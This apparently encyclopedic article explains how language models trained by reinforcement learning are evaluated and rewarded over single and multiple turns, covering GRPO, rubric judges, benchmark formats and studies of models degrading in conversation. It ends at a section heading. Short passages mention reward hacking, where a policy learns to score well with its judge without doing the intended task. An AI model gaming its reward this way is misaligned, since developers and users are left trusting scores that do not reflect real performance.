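# Single-turn and multi-turn evaluation of language models trained by reinforcement learning: how rewards are assigned across an interaction

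## Background: turns, rewards and rubrics

Single-turn and multi-turn evaluation are two ways of testing a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. In a single-turn evaluation, the model gets one complete prompt, and a grader scores its one answer. In a multi-turn evaluation, a user replies or a software tool returns a result, and the model has to respond to it. Chat assistants and coding agents work over multiple turns, but *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points to a relative lack of multi-turn benchmarks.

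The difference between single-turn and multi-turn evaluation matters especially for models trained by reinforcement learning, because the training also uses scores. Developers must decide whether to score a single answer, each answer in a conversation, or the outcome at the end of the conversation.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

A language model first learns to continue text in pretraining, using a very large collection of documents, and at this stage it does little else. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a pretrained Llama model given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies the name, then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a note on the calendar for 2009. A model with further training stops after a two-sentence answer.

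That further training is called post-training, and Lambert divides it into three kinds. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, token by token. Preference fine-tuning adjusts the model's whole answers towards what people like. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains the model on tasks whose answers a program can check. Reinforcement learning is the usual method for the third kind and a common one for the second.

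Reinforcement learning works as a loop. The model being trained is the policy, a rule that gives each possible next output a probability. The policy samples several answers to a given prompt, which differ because sampling involves chance. Something outside the policy then gives each answer a number, the reward. An optimizer changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the loop starts again with the changed policy. This requires a way to recognise better answers, but nobody has to write an ideal one.

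The scorer is the weak point, because the reward in preference training is, as Lambert describes it, at best a proxy for what the designers want. A policy trained against a proxy for long enough may find ways to score well without doing what the designers want, which researchers call reward hacking. A common precaution is a penalty that grows as the policy moves further from the initial model.

### Where the reward comes from

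The simplest scorer is an automatic check, in which a program compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. As *RubricHub* (2026) notes, this needs a task with a clear ground truth. Tasks such as writing a letter of condolence or giving medical advice do not have one.

For such tasks, developers long relied on a learned preference model. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the preference model learns to predict their choices, expressing each prediction as one number. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such models tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting, and that they need many comparisons.

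Gunjal and colleagues propose a judge with a rubric as an alternative. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, usually written for one task, and the judge is a language model that scores an answer against it. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, list readability as one advantage of rubrics, because anyone can look up which criterion an answer failed, while a preference model returns only a number.

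*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, mentions all three scorers. Rules and test cases score tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the developers replaced the conventional preference model with rubrics and a judge. The judge is the policy itself, which they train to judge and answer at the same time.

### From reward to advantage

A reward of 1 provides no new information on a problem that the policy always solves, but a lot on one that it almost never solves. Training therefore uses the advantage, which is how much better an output scored than expected.

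Older methods trained a separate model, often about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced it with something cheaper, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is still in use in DeepSeek-V4. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and the average reward of that group stands in for the expectation. For answer $i$ with reward $R_i$,

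$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Suppose that four answers out of eight are correct. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so a correct answer has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one of −1. If only two of the eight are correct, the two get about +1.73 each and the six wrong ones about −0.58: rare successes get a stronger push. (A course by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, arrives at ±0.94 for the even split, because it uses the sample standard deviation, which comes out slightly larger.)

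If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such a group silent. A group of $G$ independent answers, each correct with probability $p$, is silent with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. If the policy solves a problem one time in twenty, about two-thirds of its groups of eight give the policy nothing to learn from. A variant named Dr. GRPO omits the division by $\sigma$ because dividing changes how much weight easy and hard prompts receive.

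In its basic form, GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so it reinforces a wrong step in a solution that ends correctly as much as the right steps. The same problem arises when one reward covers many turns.

### The rubric reward

A rubric turns several judgements into one reward by a weighted average. With weights $w_j$ and criterion scores $s_j$ between 0 and 1,

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

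A user might ask for a shopping list for a dinner for six, without meat or fish, for at most 60 euros. A rubric might give weight 3 to avoiding meat and fish, weight 2 to a total within the budget with a price for each item, and weight 1 to sorting the list by shop section. One answer avoids meat and fish (score 1), states a total of 55 euros but no item prices (0.5), and lists everything in random order (0). Its reward is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 6 = 4/6, or about 0.67.

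Only some designs allow a half mark on a criterion. Gunjal and colleagues let the judge answer only yes or no to each criterion, though their formula allows finer scores. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, the judge marks each criterion from 0 to 4 and a program rescales the mark, so that a 2 becomes 0.5. Gunjal and colleagues also describe a version in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall mark, without an explicit sum. If a rubric has only one criterion and a program can check it, the formula gives the same 1 or 0 as a verifiable reward.

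The judge may have information that the policy lacks. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) give a source passage to the judge but not to the policy. They also point out that the optimizer receives only the total, not the separate scores. In the dinner example, a list that avoids meat and fish, ignores the budget and follows the shop's sections would score 1, 0 and 1. Its total would also be 4/6, so GRPO would treat the two lists as equally good.

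### What counts as a turn

So far each answer has been complete in itself. Now suppose the model can look up prices with a tool. The user asks for a menu. The model looks up two prices, one after the other, and replies with a suggestion. The user asks for a cheaper dessert. The model looks up one more price and replies again.

The number of turns in that interaction depends on the definition. Under the one in *CM2* (2026), there are two, because a turn starts with a user's query and ends with the model's final reply, and the tool calls in between are steps. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) divides turns in the same way. So do Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) in *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, where a person's feedback on a final answer separates one turn from the next. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in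 LLM Agents?* (2026), every action uses up a turn, including tool calls, which makes five. The definition in *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale* (2026) gives the highest count because it covers user messages, assistant replies, and tool calls and their results. That makes seven turns, or ten if a tool call and its result count separately.

The disagreement affects comparisons between results. If a model searches the web three times and then answers one question, the task is single-turn under the narrow definition and four-turn under the broad one. The broad definition is more useful for questions about reward, because a tool result changes the model's situation just as a user's message does. A turn is therefore one complete model output, ended by a reply from outside (a user's message or a tool's result) or by the end of the task. By this definition, the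 dinner conversation has five turns.

A trajectory is the record of a whole attempt, including every output and every reply. A trajectory sampled from the policy is also called a rollout. The interaction budget is the largest number of turns the model may take. An outcome reward is one score for the whole trajectory, given at its end, while a turn-level reward scores a particular turn. Credit assignment means deciding how much each turn contributed to the final result.

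In a single-turn interaction, the model's output affects only its own reward, whereas in a multi-turn interaction it also affects what the model sees next and therefore the rewards it can still receive.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, put this difference into the notation of decision theory. In the one-turn case the process starts from a prompt and ends as soon as the model has responded, so training maximises the expected reward of a single output, $\mathbb{E}[r(a)]$. In the other case each output $a_t$ helps to determine the next state of the world, $s_{t+1}$, and training maximises an expected sum,

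$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

in which the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An outcome reward is the special case in which every term before the last is zero.

A single answer can itself be treated as a sequence, because each token changes the context for the next. *Agent-R1* (2025), a software framework for training agents, takes this approach. Within one answer, however, the context grows only by the tokens the model writes, whereas between turns it can also gain new information from outside, such as a price or a user's objection.

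### Three test formats

The dinner task can serve as a test in three ways. In a single-turn test, the prompt contains the whole request, which is for a shopping list for six people with no meat or fish and a budget of 60 euros. The model writes the list, the judge scores it against the rubric, and the test ends.

A fixed-history test spreads the same facts over an existing conversation. The user asks for dinner ideas for six, and an assistant suggests roast chicken. The user explains that the guests eat no meat or fish and that the limit is 60 euros. The assistant proposes mushroom risotto instead, and the user asks for the shopping list. The model under test receives this whole transcript at once, including the assistant's earlier replies, which it did not write, and produces only the list.

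Such a test contains many turns but scores one reply. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for spoken dialogue, uses conversations of three to eight turns. It loads the full history, including the assistant's turns, and the judge scores only the response to the last user message. In the formal terms above, this is a one-turn problem with a long prompt, since nothing the model writes can influence anything later. The format can show whether a model keeps track of what a user said earlier, but not whether it would have asked about the guests' diet or how it would have recovered from its own bad suggestion.

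In a live multi-turn test, the model's own outputs determine what it sees next. Another language model often plays the user and is given the facts of the case. This simulated user might open by asking only for help with a dinner for six. If the model asks about diets, the user mentions the restriction immediately. If it proposes chicken, the user objects and the model has to start again. If it moves too quickly to a shopping list, the user may never mention the budget. The rubric for the final list can stay the same in all three formats.

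A test is live if the model's replies shape the rest of the conversation, regardless of how many replies are scored. In TurnFlow, a simulated user reacts to the model throughout, but the judge scores only the final response. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), a platform for testing programs that choose which model should answer each message, has a static track in which nine models answered every recorded turn in its original context. This track produces scores for many replies in each conversation, but none of those replies affects the next message.

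Some tests fall in between. The model answers each message in turn, but the user's messages come from a recording. Gosai and colleagues avoid this arrangement because the model's replies can diverge from the recorded conversation. If the model first suggests risotto, a recorded complaint about the chicken makes no sense, and neither do the criteria that depend on it. A test described as "multi-turn" may therefore not respond to the model at all. Chen and colleagues compare eight benchmarks with several turns, including their own, and the other side reacts to what the model does in only four.

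Fixed histories still appeal because every model gets the same context, which makes comparisons clean, and Gosai and colleagues chose them for this reason. In a live test, two models given the same request can be in different conversations by the second message.

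## How a single-turn evaluation works and why it is the default

In a single-turn test, every model answers the same prompt and nothing follows the answer, so the conversations cannot diverge. The rubric study by Bhattarai and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory illustrates the whole procedure, since each training example and each test item consists of one question and one answer.

### One study from question to score

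GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, analyses roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents and writes questions about each one. The questions have to make sense to someone who has not seen the document. Each comes with a source passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria, which list the elements and terms that an answer should contain. A program discards incomplete examples, but no person annotates the criteria. Of the 100,000 or so questions, 70% are used for training, 15% for choosing settings and 15% for the final test.

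The policy is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which receives only the question. For each update it writes 32 answers to each of 64 questions. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, reads the question, the answer, the passage and the rubric, and returns a score for every criterion. The reward is the weighted average of these scores, or zero if the judge's output is malformed.

The advantage differs slightly from the basic GRPO formula. Bhattarai and colleagues compare each answer with the average of the other answers to the same question, leaving out the answer itself:

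$$A_i = \frac{R_i - b_i}{\sigma}, \qquad b_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j,$$

where $G$ is the number of answers and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of their rewards. With 32 answers this makes the numerator about 3% larger than the distance from the ordinary mean. If an answer scores 0.8 and the other 31 average 0.5, the numerator is 0.3, and every token of the answer receives the same advantage.

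On the test questions, the original model earned 26.1% of the available rubric score. A version trained to imitate answers drawn from the same documents reached 41.8%, and the version trained with GRPO reached 71.7%. The comparison favours GRPO because the judge that scored the test also supplied the rewards for GRPO training, whereas the imitating model never trained on a judge's scores.

Bhattarai and colleagues also tested the model on four benchmarks unrelated to their documents or their judge. GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics problems. GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice science questions, and Diamond is a selected subset of those questions.

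| Benchmark | Before (%) | After GRPO (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.53 | 85.44 | +0.91 |
| MATH | 50.06 | 52.88 | +2.82 |
| GPQA Main | 25.22 | 33.93 | +8.71 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.24 | 32.32 | +8.08 |

The gains are largest on GPQA, and Bhattarai and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between its questions and the training questions. But the original model did no better than guessing, which would score about 25% on these four-option questions. The Diamond subset has only 198 questions, so a gain of 8.08 points amounts to 16 more correct answers. There is also no transfer result for the imitating model, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the rubric reward rather than extra practice on scientific questions.

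Bhattarai and colleagues left much untested, and they acknowledge most of these gaps. They trained one model size on one family of documents, in a single run, and do not report how results vary across random seeds. They used one family of judges and did not check its scores against those of human graders. They concede that the policy may have learned to score well with this particular judge, a form of reward hacking that a test with the same judge cannot detect.

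The paper also restricts training and testing to one turn, and describes an extension to several turns as "straightforward in the framework but not validated here". The formulas could be applied to a whole conversation instead of a single answer, but all its turns would then have the same advantage.

### Conversations that count as one prompt

Rubric training usually starts from short, complete questions. The medical training set of Gunjal and colleagues has about 20,000 of them, averaging 45 words each. One asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The prompt includes his weight and all the laboratory values, so answering requires no further information.

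For testing, Gunjal and colleagues used HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations and more than 48,000 criteria written by physicians. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn interaction, lists HealthBench as a multi-turn test and reports that its conversations average 2.6 turns, with a maximum of 19.

The procedure is still a fixed-history test. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models the 610 HealthBench conversations about mental health, with the messages unchanged, and collected one reply per conversation from each model. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the same procedure, in which the model reads the complete conversation and answers the user's final message. Gunjal and colleagues also sampled one response per prompt.

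HealthBench criteria carry between −10 and 10 points, and a negative criterion describes something the reply should not do. The score is the sum of the points for all criteria that apply to the reply, divided by the sum of all positive points in the rubric. Suppose a rubric has criteria worth 10, 5 and −8. A reply that meets the first and makes the mistake described in the third scores (10 − 8) / 15, or about 0.13. A reply that only makes the mistake scores about −0.53. All the points are for the last reply, even if the rubric refers to something the user mentioned earlier.

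The headline result of Gunjal and colleagues is a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench over training with a judge that gives a mark from 1 to 10 without a rubric. On GPQA Diamond the relative improvement was up to 7%. A smaller experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing, helps to explain the gain:

| What the training judge received | HealthBench score (%) |
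|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 23.9 |
| A reference answer as well | 31.7 |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8 |

A reference answer alone and a rubric alone each added about 8 points, while a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. Rubrics written by a model with access to good answers worked about as well as those written by humans. In the main comparison, however, GPT-4o-mini judged responses in both training and testing, the same weakness as in the Los Alamos study. The test consists of conversations, but Gunjal and colleagues list dialogue and tool use among the settings that still need validation.

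In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) also trained on HealthBench, using 4,000 of its examples for training and the remaining 1,000 for testing. Their method optimizes one group of criteria at a time, such as accuracy or completeness, and raised the score of a 14-billion-parameter model from 0.762 to 0.788. In their notation, each example is a query with one complete answer, so any earlier messages are part of the query.

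Some single-turn evaluations omit even the conversation history. HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, has 525 examples, of which 115 contain at least two user messages. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a multi-agent diagnostic system, reports that the benchmark's reference test program gives the model only the last user message. A model may then be asked for a table without being told what the table is about, although the rubric is written for a model that has this information. When the diagnostic system received the full conversation, its score rose, and the entire gain came from the examples with more than one user message.

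One practical reason to score only the last reply is that human labels for it can be more reliable. In *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark for crisis support, the model writes all the assistant's replies in 419 multi-turn tasks, but only the final one is scored. Clinicians also labeled individual turns, but their agreement was about 0.03 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement on rubric labels for the final turn of the same conversations was 0.64. The developers therefore withdrew their analysis of individual turns.

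They also tried giving credit for a criterion met at any turn. Another 13.5% of the criteria then counted as met, and agreement between the automatic scores and the clinicians fell from 0.810 to 0.612. This drop does not show which rule is better, because the clinicians had instructions to grade the final turn.

### How common single-turn tests are in 2026

Researchers disagree about how dominant single-turn evaluation still is. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that open training and evaluation data focus on single-turn settings. *RankJudge* (2026), which concerns tests for judges, describes a shift from single-turn to multi-turn benchmarks.

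*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* are both technical reports from 2026. *Rufus-Air* describes how a team at Amazon trained an open model in eight stages, seven of which use reinforcement learning. The following counts group the rows of both reports' main results by format.

| Report | One prompt, one answer | Written conversation, last reply | Live, with tools only | Live, with a simulated user |
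|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 10 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | 12 | 1 | 9 | 0 |

The written conversation in the DeepSeek-V4 row is very long and tests retrieval, and one of the single-prompt tests also has a very long input. A narrow majority of the rows, 24 of 42, depend on one output per attempt. The live tests mostly involve coding, searching the web and operating other software, and DeepSeek's coding and search agents may take up to 500 steps. Only three rows include a user who replies to the model, and all three come from one customer-service benchmark.

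The two reports suggest that developers now routinely test tool use over many turns but rarely run live tests of conversation with a person. They are a small sample, though, and both describe models trained for agentic work. In the rubric studies by Bhattarai, Gunjal, Lan and their colleagues, each score applies to a single answer.

A single-turn test can be used even for a task that normally involves feedback. To estimate DeepSeek-V4's rating in programming contests, its developers generated 32 solutions to each problem, drew ten of them, and treated these, in random order, as one contestant's successive submissions. A human contestant would revise a failed program before resubmitting it, but the model wrote none of these submissions in response to an earlier failure.

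### Why developers keep using them

Single-turn evaluation is the default partly because the data already exist. *MUSIC* (2025), a paper on preference models for conversations, finds that widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs, or of conversations that differ only in the last turn. According to *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), multi-turn examples are substantially more expensive to collect and curate, and developers typically add a small number of them to mostly single-turn data.

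Researchers may also choose a single-turn subset because it is the most uniform part of a dataset. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents software for scoring with rubrics and demonstrates it by training a small model. For this, they chose 402 single-turn prompts from AdvancedIF, a benchmark for following instructions. The number of criteria per prompt varied least in this subset, from 4 to 9, and they wanted to reduce confounding from that variation. They do not mention the number of turns as a confound, but their choice also excluded multi-turn conversations.

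Even this simple setting needs care. In Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, the average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but they had picked the best of ten checkpoints (saved versions of the model) on those same prompts, which inflates the apparent gain. When they generated new answers and used a different judge, the gain was 0.023 and no longer statistically significant. They point out that because both changed at once, the check cannot show which one made the gain smaller.

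Rescoring stored answers avoids that ambiguity. Flathers and colleagues saved one reply per model and conversation and had three judges from different companies grade the same texts, so any difference between the scores came from the judges. One judge was clearly more lenient than the other two, but all three ranked the 20 models in nearly the same order. Because the prompts were fixed, the researchers could also check their results against OpenAI's published figures. On the 1,000 hardest HealthBench conversations, their setup gave GPT-4.1 a score of 0.157, compared with the published 0.16.

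A new judge can also grade stored live conversations. Adding a new model is harder because its replies will lead to conversations that nobody has recorded, so the tester has to run the same simulated user or tool environment again. If a company has withdrawn the model that played the user, the tester can't repeat the test exactly.

Single-turn tests don't need a user, real or simulated, to reply to the model. Graf and colleagues describe simulating users as a challenge in itself and collecting real conversations at scale as expensive. Chang and colleagues, who use Claude Sonnet 5 as the customer in their customer-service tests, warn that the choice of simulator alone changes the scores.

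Training is also simpler, because the reward clearly belongs to the one output. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that methods such as GRPO assume that a reward directly follows an action. In a longer task, the result may be known only after many actions, so credit for it must be assigned among them.

Finally, there is the cost of judging. Each update in the Los Alamos study needs

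$$64 \times 32 = 2{,}048$$

judge calls. Bhattarai and colleagues report that these calls dominate the running time, which is why they spread them over 32 parallel workers. If every attempt had ten turns and the judge scored each of them, an update would need 20,480 calls. Some designs use a separate call for each criterion, as Autorubric does by default. With eight criteria, the figures would be 16,384 calls for single answers and 163,840 for ten turns.

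The calls would also become longer, because the judge normally has to read the first nine turns to score the tenth. Scoring all ten turns one by one means reading 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 turns per conversation. A single judgement at the end requires reading only ten turns and keeps the number of calls at 2,048, but it doesn't score each turn separately.

The financial cost can be modest. Rao and Callison-Burch paid about $12 for the judge over 50 updates, with 32 prompts per update and 8 answers to each. That is 12,800 answers at just under a tenth of a cent each. Most research groups could still afford ten times as much. Cost is therefore a stronger argument for single-turn scoring in large training runs, where the judge must score thousands of answers at every update, than in small experiments or one-time tests.

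### What a single-turn test can answer

A single-turn test works well for measuring whether a model can solve a problem when it has all the information it needs. Because the questions stay the same, it also shows whether training has changed this ability. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) argues for interactive tests but grants that a fixed input and a single reference answer allow comparison under standard conditions. A single-turn test also closely matches the real task when a program sends a model a complete document and uses the one summary it gets back.

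Scoring the test with a rubric can also show which requirements a model tends to miss. Rao and Callison-Burch found the largest gains in style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet. An earlier reply could not have caused these failures, because each test had only one reply.

A fixed conversation history lets an evaluation test memory, but, as *One Battle After Another* (2025) notes, it doesn't show how a model's own replies would affect the rest of the conversation. For this reason, Flathers and colleagues warn against treating scores on fixed conversations as evidence that a model is safe or effective for mental-health support.

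Single-turn results are also needed to interpret multi-turn ones. A model may reply poorly at the end of a conversation because of the conversation itself or because it can't do the task at all. Graf and colleagues distinguish these causes by pairing each conversation with a single prompt that contains the same final request and comparing the model's two answers.

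## Whether single-turn ability carries over to several turns

In the paired test by Graf and colleagues, the final message of each conversation is complete on its own. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) studies a harder case, in which the user starts with a vague request and supplies the details over several messages.

### One task, given at once or in pieces

Laban and Hayashi start from existing single-turn tests. They use GPT-4o to split each problem into pieces, called shards, and check the result by hand. In one problem from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour but two melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he needs to have 60. The first shard always states the general goal, which here is to find how long it will take until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The others add that the fight is with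 his sister, how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants and how fast they melt.

A simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, then reveals at most one shard per turn, choosing the one that best fits the conversation and rephrasing it. Another component classifies each reply as an attempted answer or something else, such as a question, and every attempt is scored. The conversation ends when an attempt is correct or no shards remain. The tested model is not told that more information will follow.

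If anything, this scoring favours the conversation, because the model may make several attempts and needs only one to be correct, whereas with a single prompt it gets one attempt.

A control condition puts all the shards into one prompt as a bulleted list. If the splitting had lost information or made the wording confusing, models would do badly here too. On average they kept 95.1% of their original performance. GPT-4.1 scored as follows, out of 100:

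| Task | Original prompt | Shards as one list | One shard per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Writing a database query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software functions | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing a table in a sentence | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarising documents with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The full experiment covered 15 models and 600 instructions, with ten runs of each combination. Every model did worse on every task when the information came in pieces, and the average loss was 39% of the original score. Two models trained to reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the rest. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two shards was enough to lower performance.

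### Aptitude and unreliability

The ten runs let Laban and Hayashi ask whether a model has lost the ability to do a task or has become erratic. For the set $S$ of scores on one instruction, they define aptitude $A$ and unreliability $U$ as

$$A = P_{90}(S), \qquad U = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S),$$

where $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude is thus a near-best result, and unreliability is the distance between a near-best and a near-worst one. Suppose a model solves an instruction in all ten runs when it gets the whole prompt, but only in six of ten conversations. Its average falls from 100 to 60. Its aptitude stays at 100, and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100.

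Across the 15 models, aptitude fell by 16% on average while unreliability rose by 112%. Laban and Hayashi conclude that the models can still do the tasks but become unreliable because they guess missing details early, offer a full solution too soon, and then stick to it. Removing the randomness from sampling did not help much. With randomness at its lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 points with a complete prompt but still about 32 in conversation.

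Aptitude and unreliability are coarse measures for the four tasks that a model either passes or fails. Over ten runs, an instruction that a model solves eight times and one that it solves twice both get an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. Aptitude therefore shows whether a model sometimes succeeds, and it can stay the same while typical performance falls sharply. The finding that models lose reliability rather than ability depends partly on this measure.

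### Newer models

The 39% figure is for models from 2025 or earlier. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the comparison on the same six kinds of task with five models, some of them much newer. All five still did worse in conversation, by an average of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B.

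Luna's 13.7-point loss is not directly comparable with the original results because the retest removed sampling randomness and scored only the last reply, among other changes. GPT-4o was tested in both studies, and its average over the six tasks fell by about 28 points in the first but only 19 in the second. Within the retest, Luna's loss is nearly 30% smaller than GPT-4o's, which suggests real but incomplete progress. Grok 4.5 had the best single-prompt score but not the smallest loss.

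In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) tested ten models, again including Luna, on 750 questions that require facts from several documents. When the models answered from memory, their average score fell by 17% in conversation. When they could use a search system, the loss was 11.7% if each search query contained all the user's messages so far, and 16.3% if it contained only the latest one. Run-to-run unreliability rose by 47%. Some of the loss with search arises before the model does anything, because a fragment such as "that person also directed a film" makes a poor query.

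Both retests found losses smaller than 39%, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the task and the set-up. In a third study, from February 2026, GPT-5.2's score on the four pass-or-fail tasks fell from above 90% to 48.5%. None of the three studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

### Is the user's intent missing?

That third study is Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, and it disputes the diagnosis of unreliability. Its argument splits a model's performance into two parts. If $C$ is the conversation so far, $I$ a possible intent of the user and $R$ a response, then

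$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_I P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C).$$

The first factor is the ability to carry out a task once it is clear, and the second is the ability to work out what the user wants. Users leave things out, so the same words can fit several intents, and the model then assumes what an average user would mean. A larger model would only estimate that average more accurately. Liu, Zhu and their co-authors conclude that neither scale nor better training alone can close the gap.

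They instead propose a mediator, a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for the assistant to answer. Another model writes the mediator's guidelines from five examples per task, each pairing a failed conversation with a single prompt that worked. With the mediator, GPT-5.2's score rose from 48.5% to 72.6%, and the other two models gained 20 and 21 points. A memory system that retrieves facts from earlier in the conversation added only about 3 points for GPT-4o-mini.

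As further support, they cite a relative loss of about 60% that is nearly constant across the 15 original models. This appears to be a misreading, because in Laban and Hayashi's results the models kept about 61% of their performance on average.

The theoretical argument is sound for the first turn, because no model can know how fast Jay works before the user mentions it. But by the last turn the user has revealed every shard, and the list condition shows that the shards are enough. The mediator has no extra facts about the problem. One of its guidelines is to collect all the numbers the user gave and ignore the assistant's replies, which any model could learn to do. Liu and colleagues themselves accept that the facts are usually in the context and that the model fails to apply them.

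An experiment by Laban and Hayashi supports the same point. They added a final message that restated every shard. Averaged over four tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when it received the list without the preceding conversation. The conversation lowered the score by about 14 points, even though the final message contained the whole task.

### Training the gap away

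In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) directly tested the claim that training cannot help by training five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They did not use reinforcement learning or a stronger model as a teacher for the answers.

In the first stage, each model learns to imitate conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for a missing detail, and answers only when the user has supplied everything. The final answers are correct ones that the same model wrote when given all the shards as a list. The second stage runs two copies of the model: the original, which receives the list, and a copy in training, which receives the conversation, including its own earlier replies. At each token of the final answer, training moves that copy's next-token probabilities closer to the original's. The model thus learns to answer at the end of a conversation as it would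 have answered a single prompt.

Two measures describe the result. Attainment is the new score in conversation divided by the original score on the list. Recovery is the share of the original gap that training closed. On school maths:

| Model | List, before (%) | Conversation, before (%) | Conversation, after (%) | Attainment | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100% | 100% |
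| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 93% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 94% | 82% |
| Phi-4-14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 92% | 75% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the first stage alone reached 55.6%, so learning to wait explains less than half of the gain. Adding the second stage with prewritten earlier replies raised the result to 60.0%. Letting the model write its own earlier replies during training raised it to 71.7%, the largest increase.

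These results contradict the claim that better training alone cannot close the gap, at least for this benchmark. The models received no history of an individual user, which the mediator's theory requires. However, the cooperative user always supplied every detail eventually, and the training conversations came from the same splitting procedure as the test. A model that has learned to wait for the last shard may wait too long with a user who considers the request complete. Training also lowered the smallest model's score on the list by 7.6 points. The mediator's theory remains plausible for information that the user never gives, which the benchmark doesn't test.

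Graf and colleagues remove hidden intent by making each user message a self-contained request on a related topic. Another model has written the earlier replies. A judge compares a model's reply to the last request in the conversation with the same model's reply to that request alone. If the conversation made no difference, the reply given in the conversation should win half of the comparisons. It won 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat, 42.0% for GPT-4.1 and 47.6% for GPT-5.2, but 53.2% for Qwen 3 8B, which did slightly better with the conversation. For most of the ten models, a related conversation makes replies worse even when the user leaves nothing out.

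Training also reduced this gap. Graf and colleagues added 10,000 synthetic conversations to the instruction fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3, and its win rate against its own single-turn replies rose from 30.1% to 42.9%. Using 20,000 conversations in preference fine-tuning raised the win rate from 35.0% to 44.2%, so both models remained below 50%. The score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, dropped from 66.7 to 61.4 with the instruction fine-tuning and stayed at 68.0 with the preference fine-tuning.

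### The effect of a model's own replies

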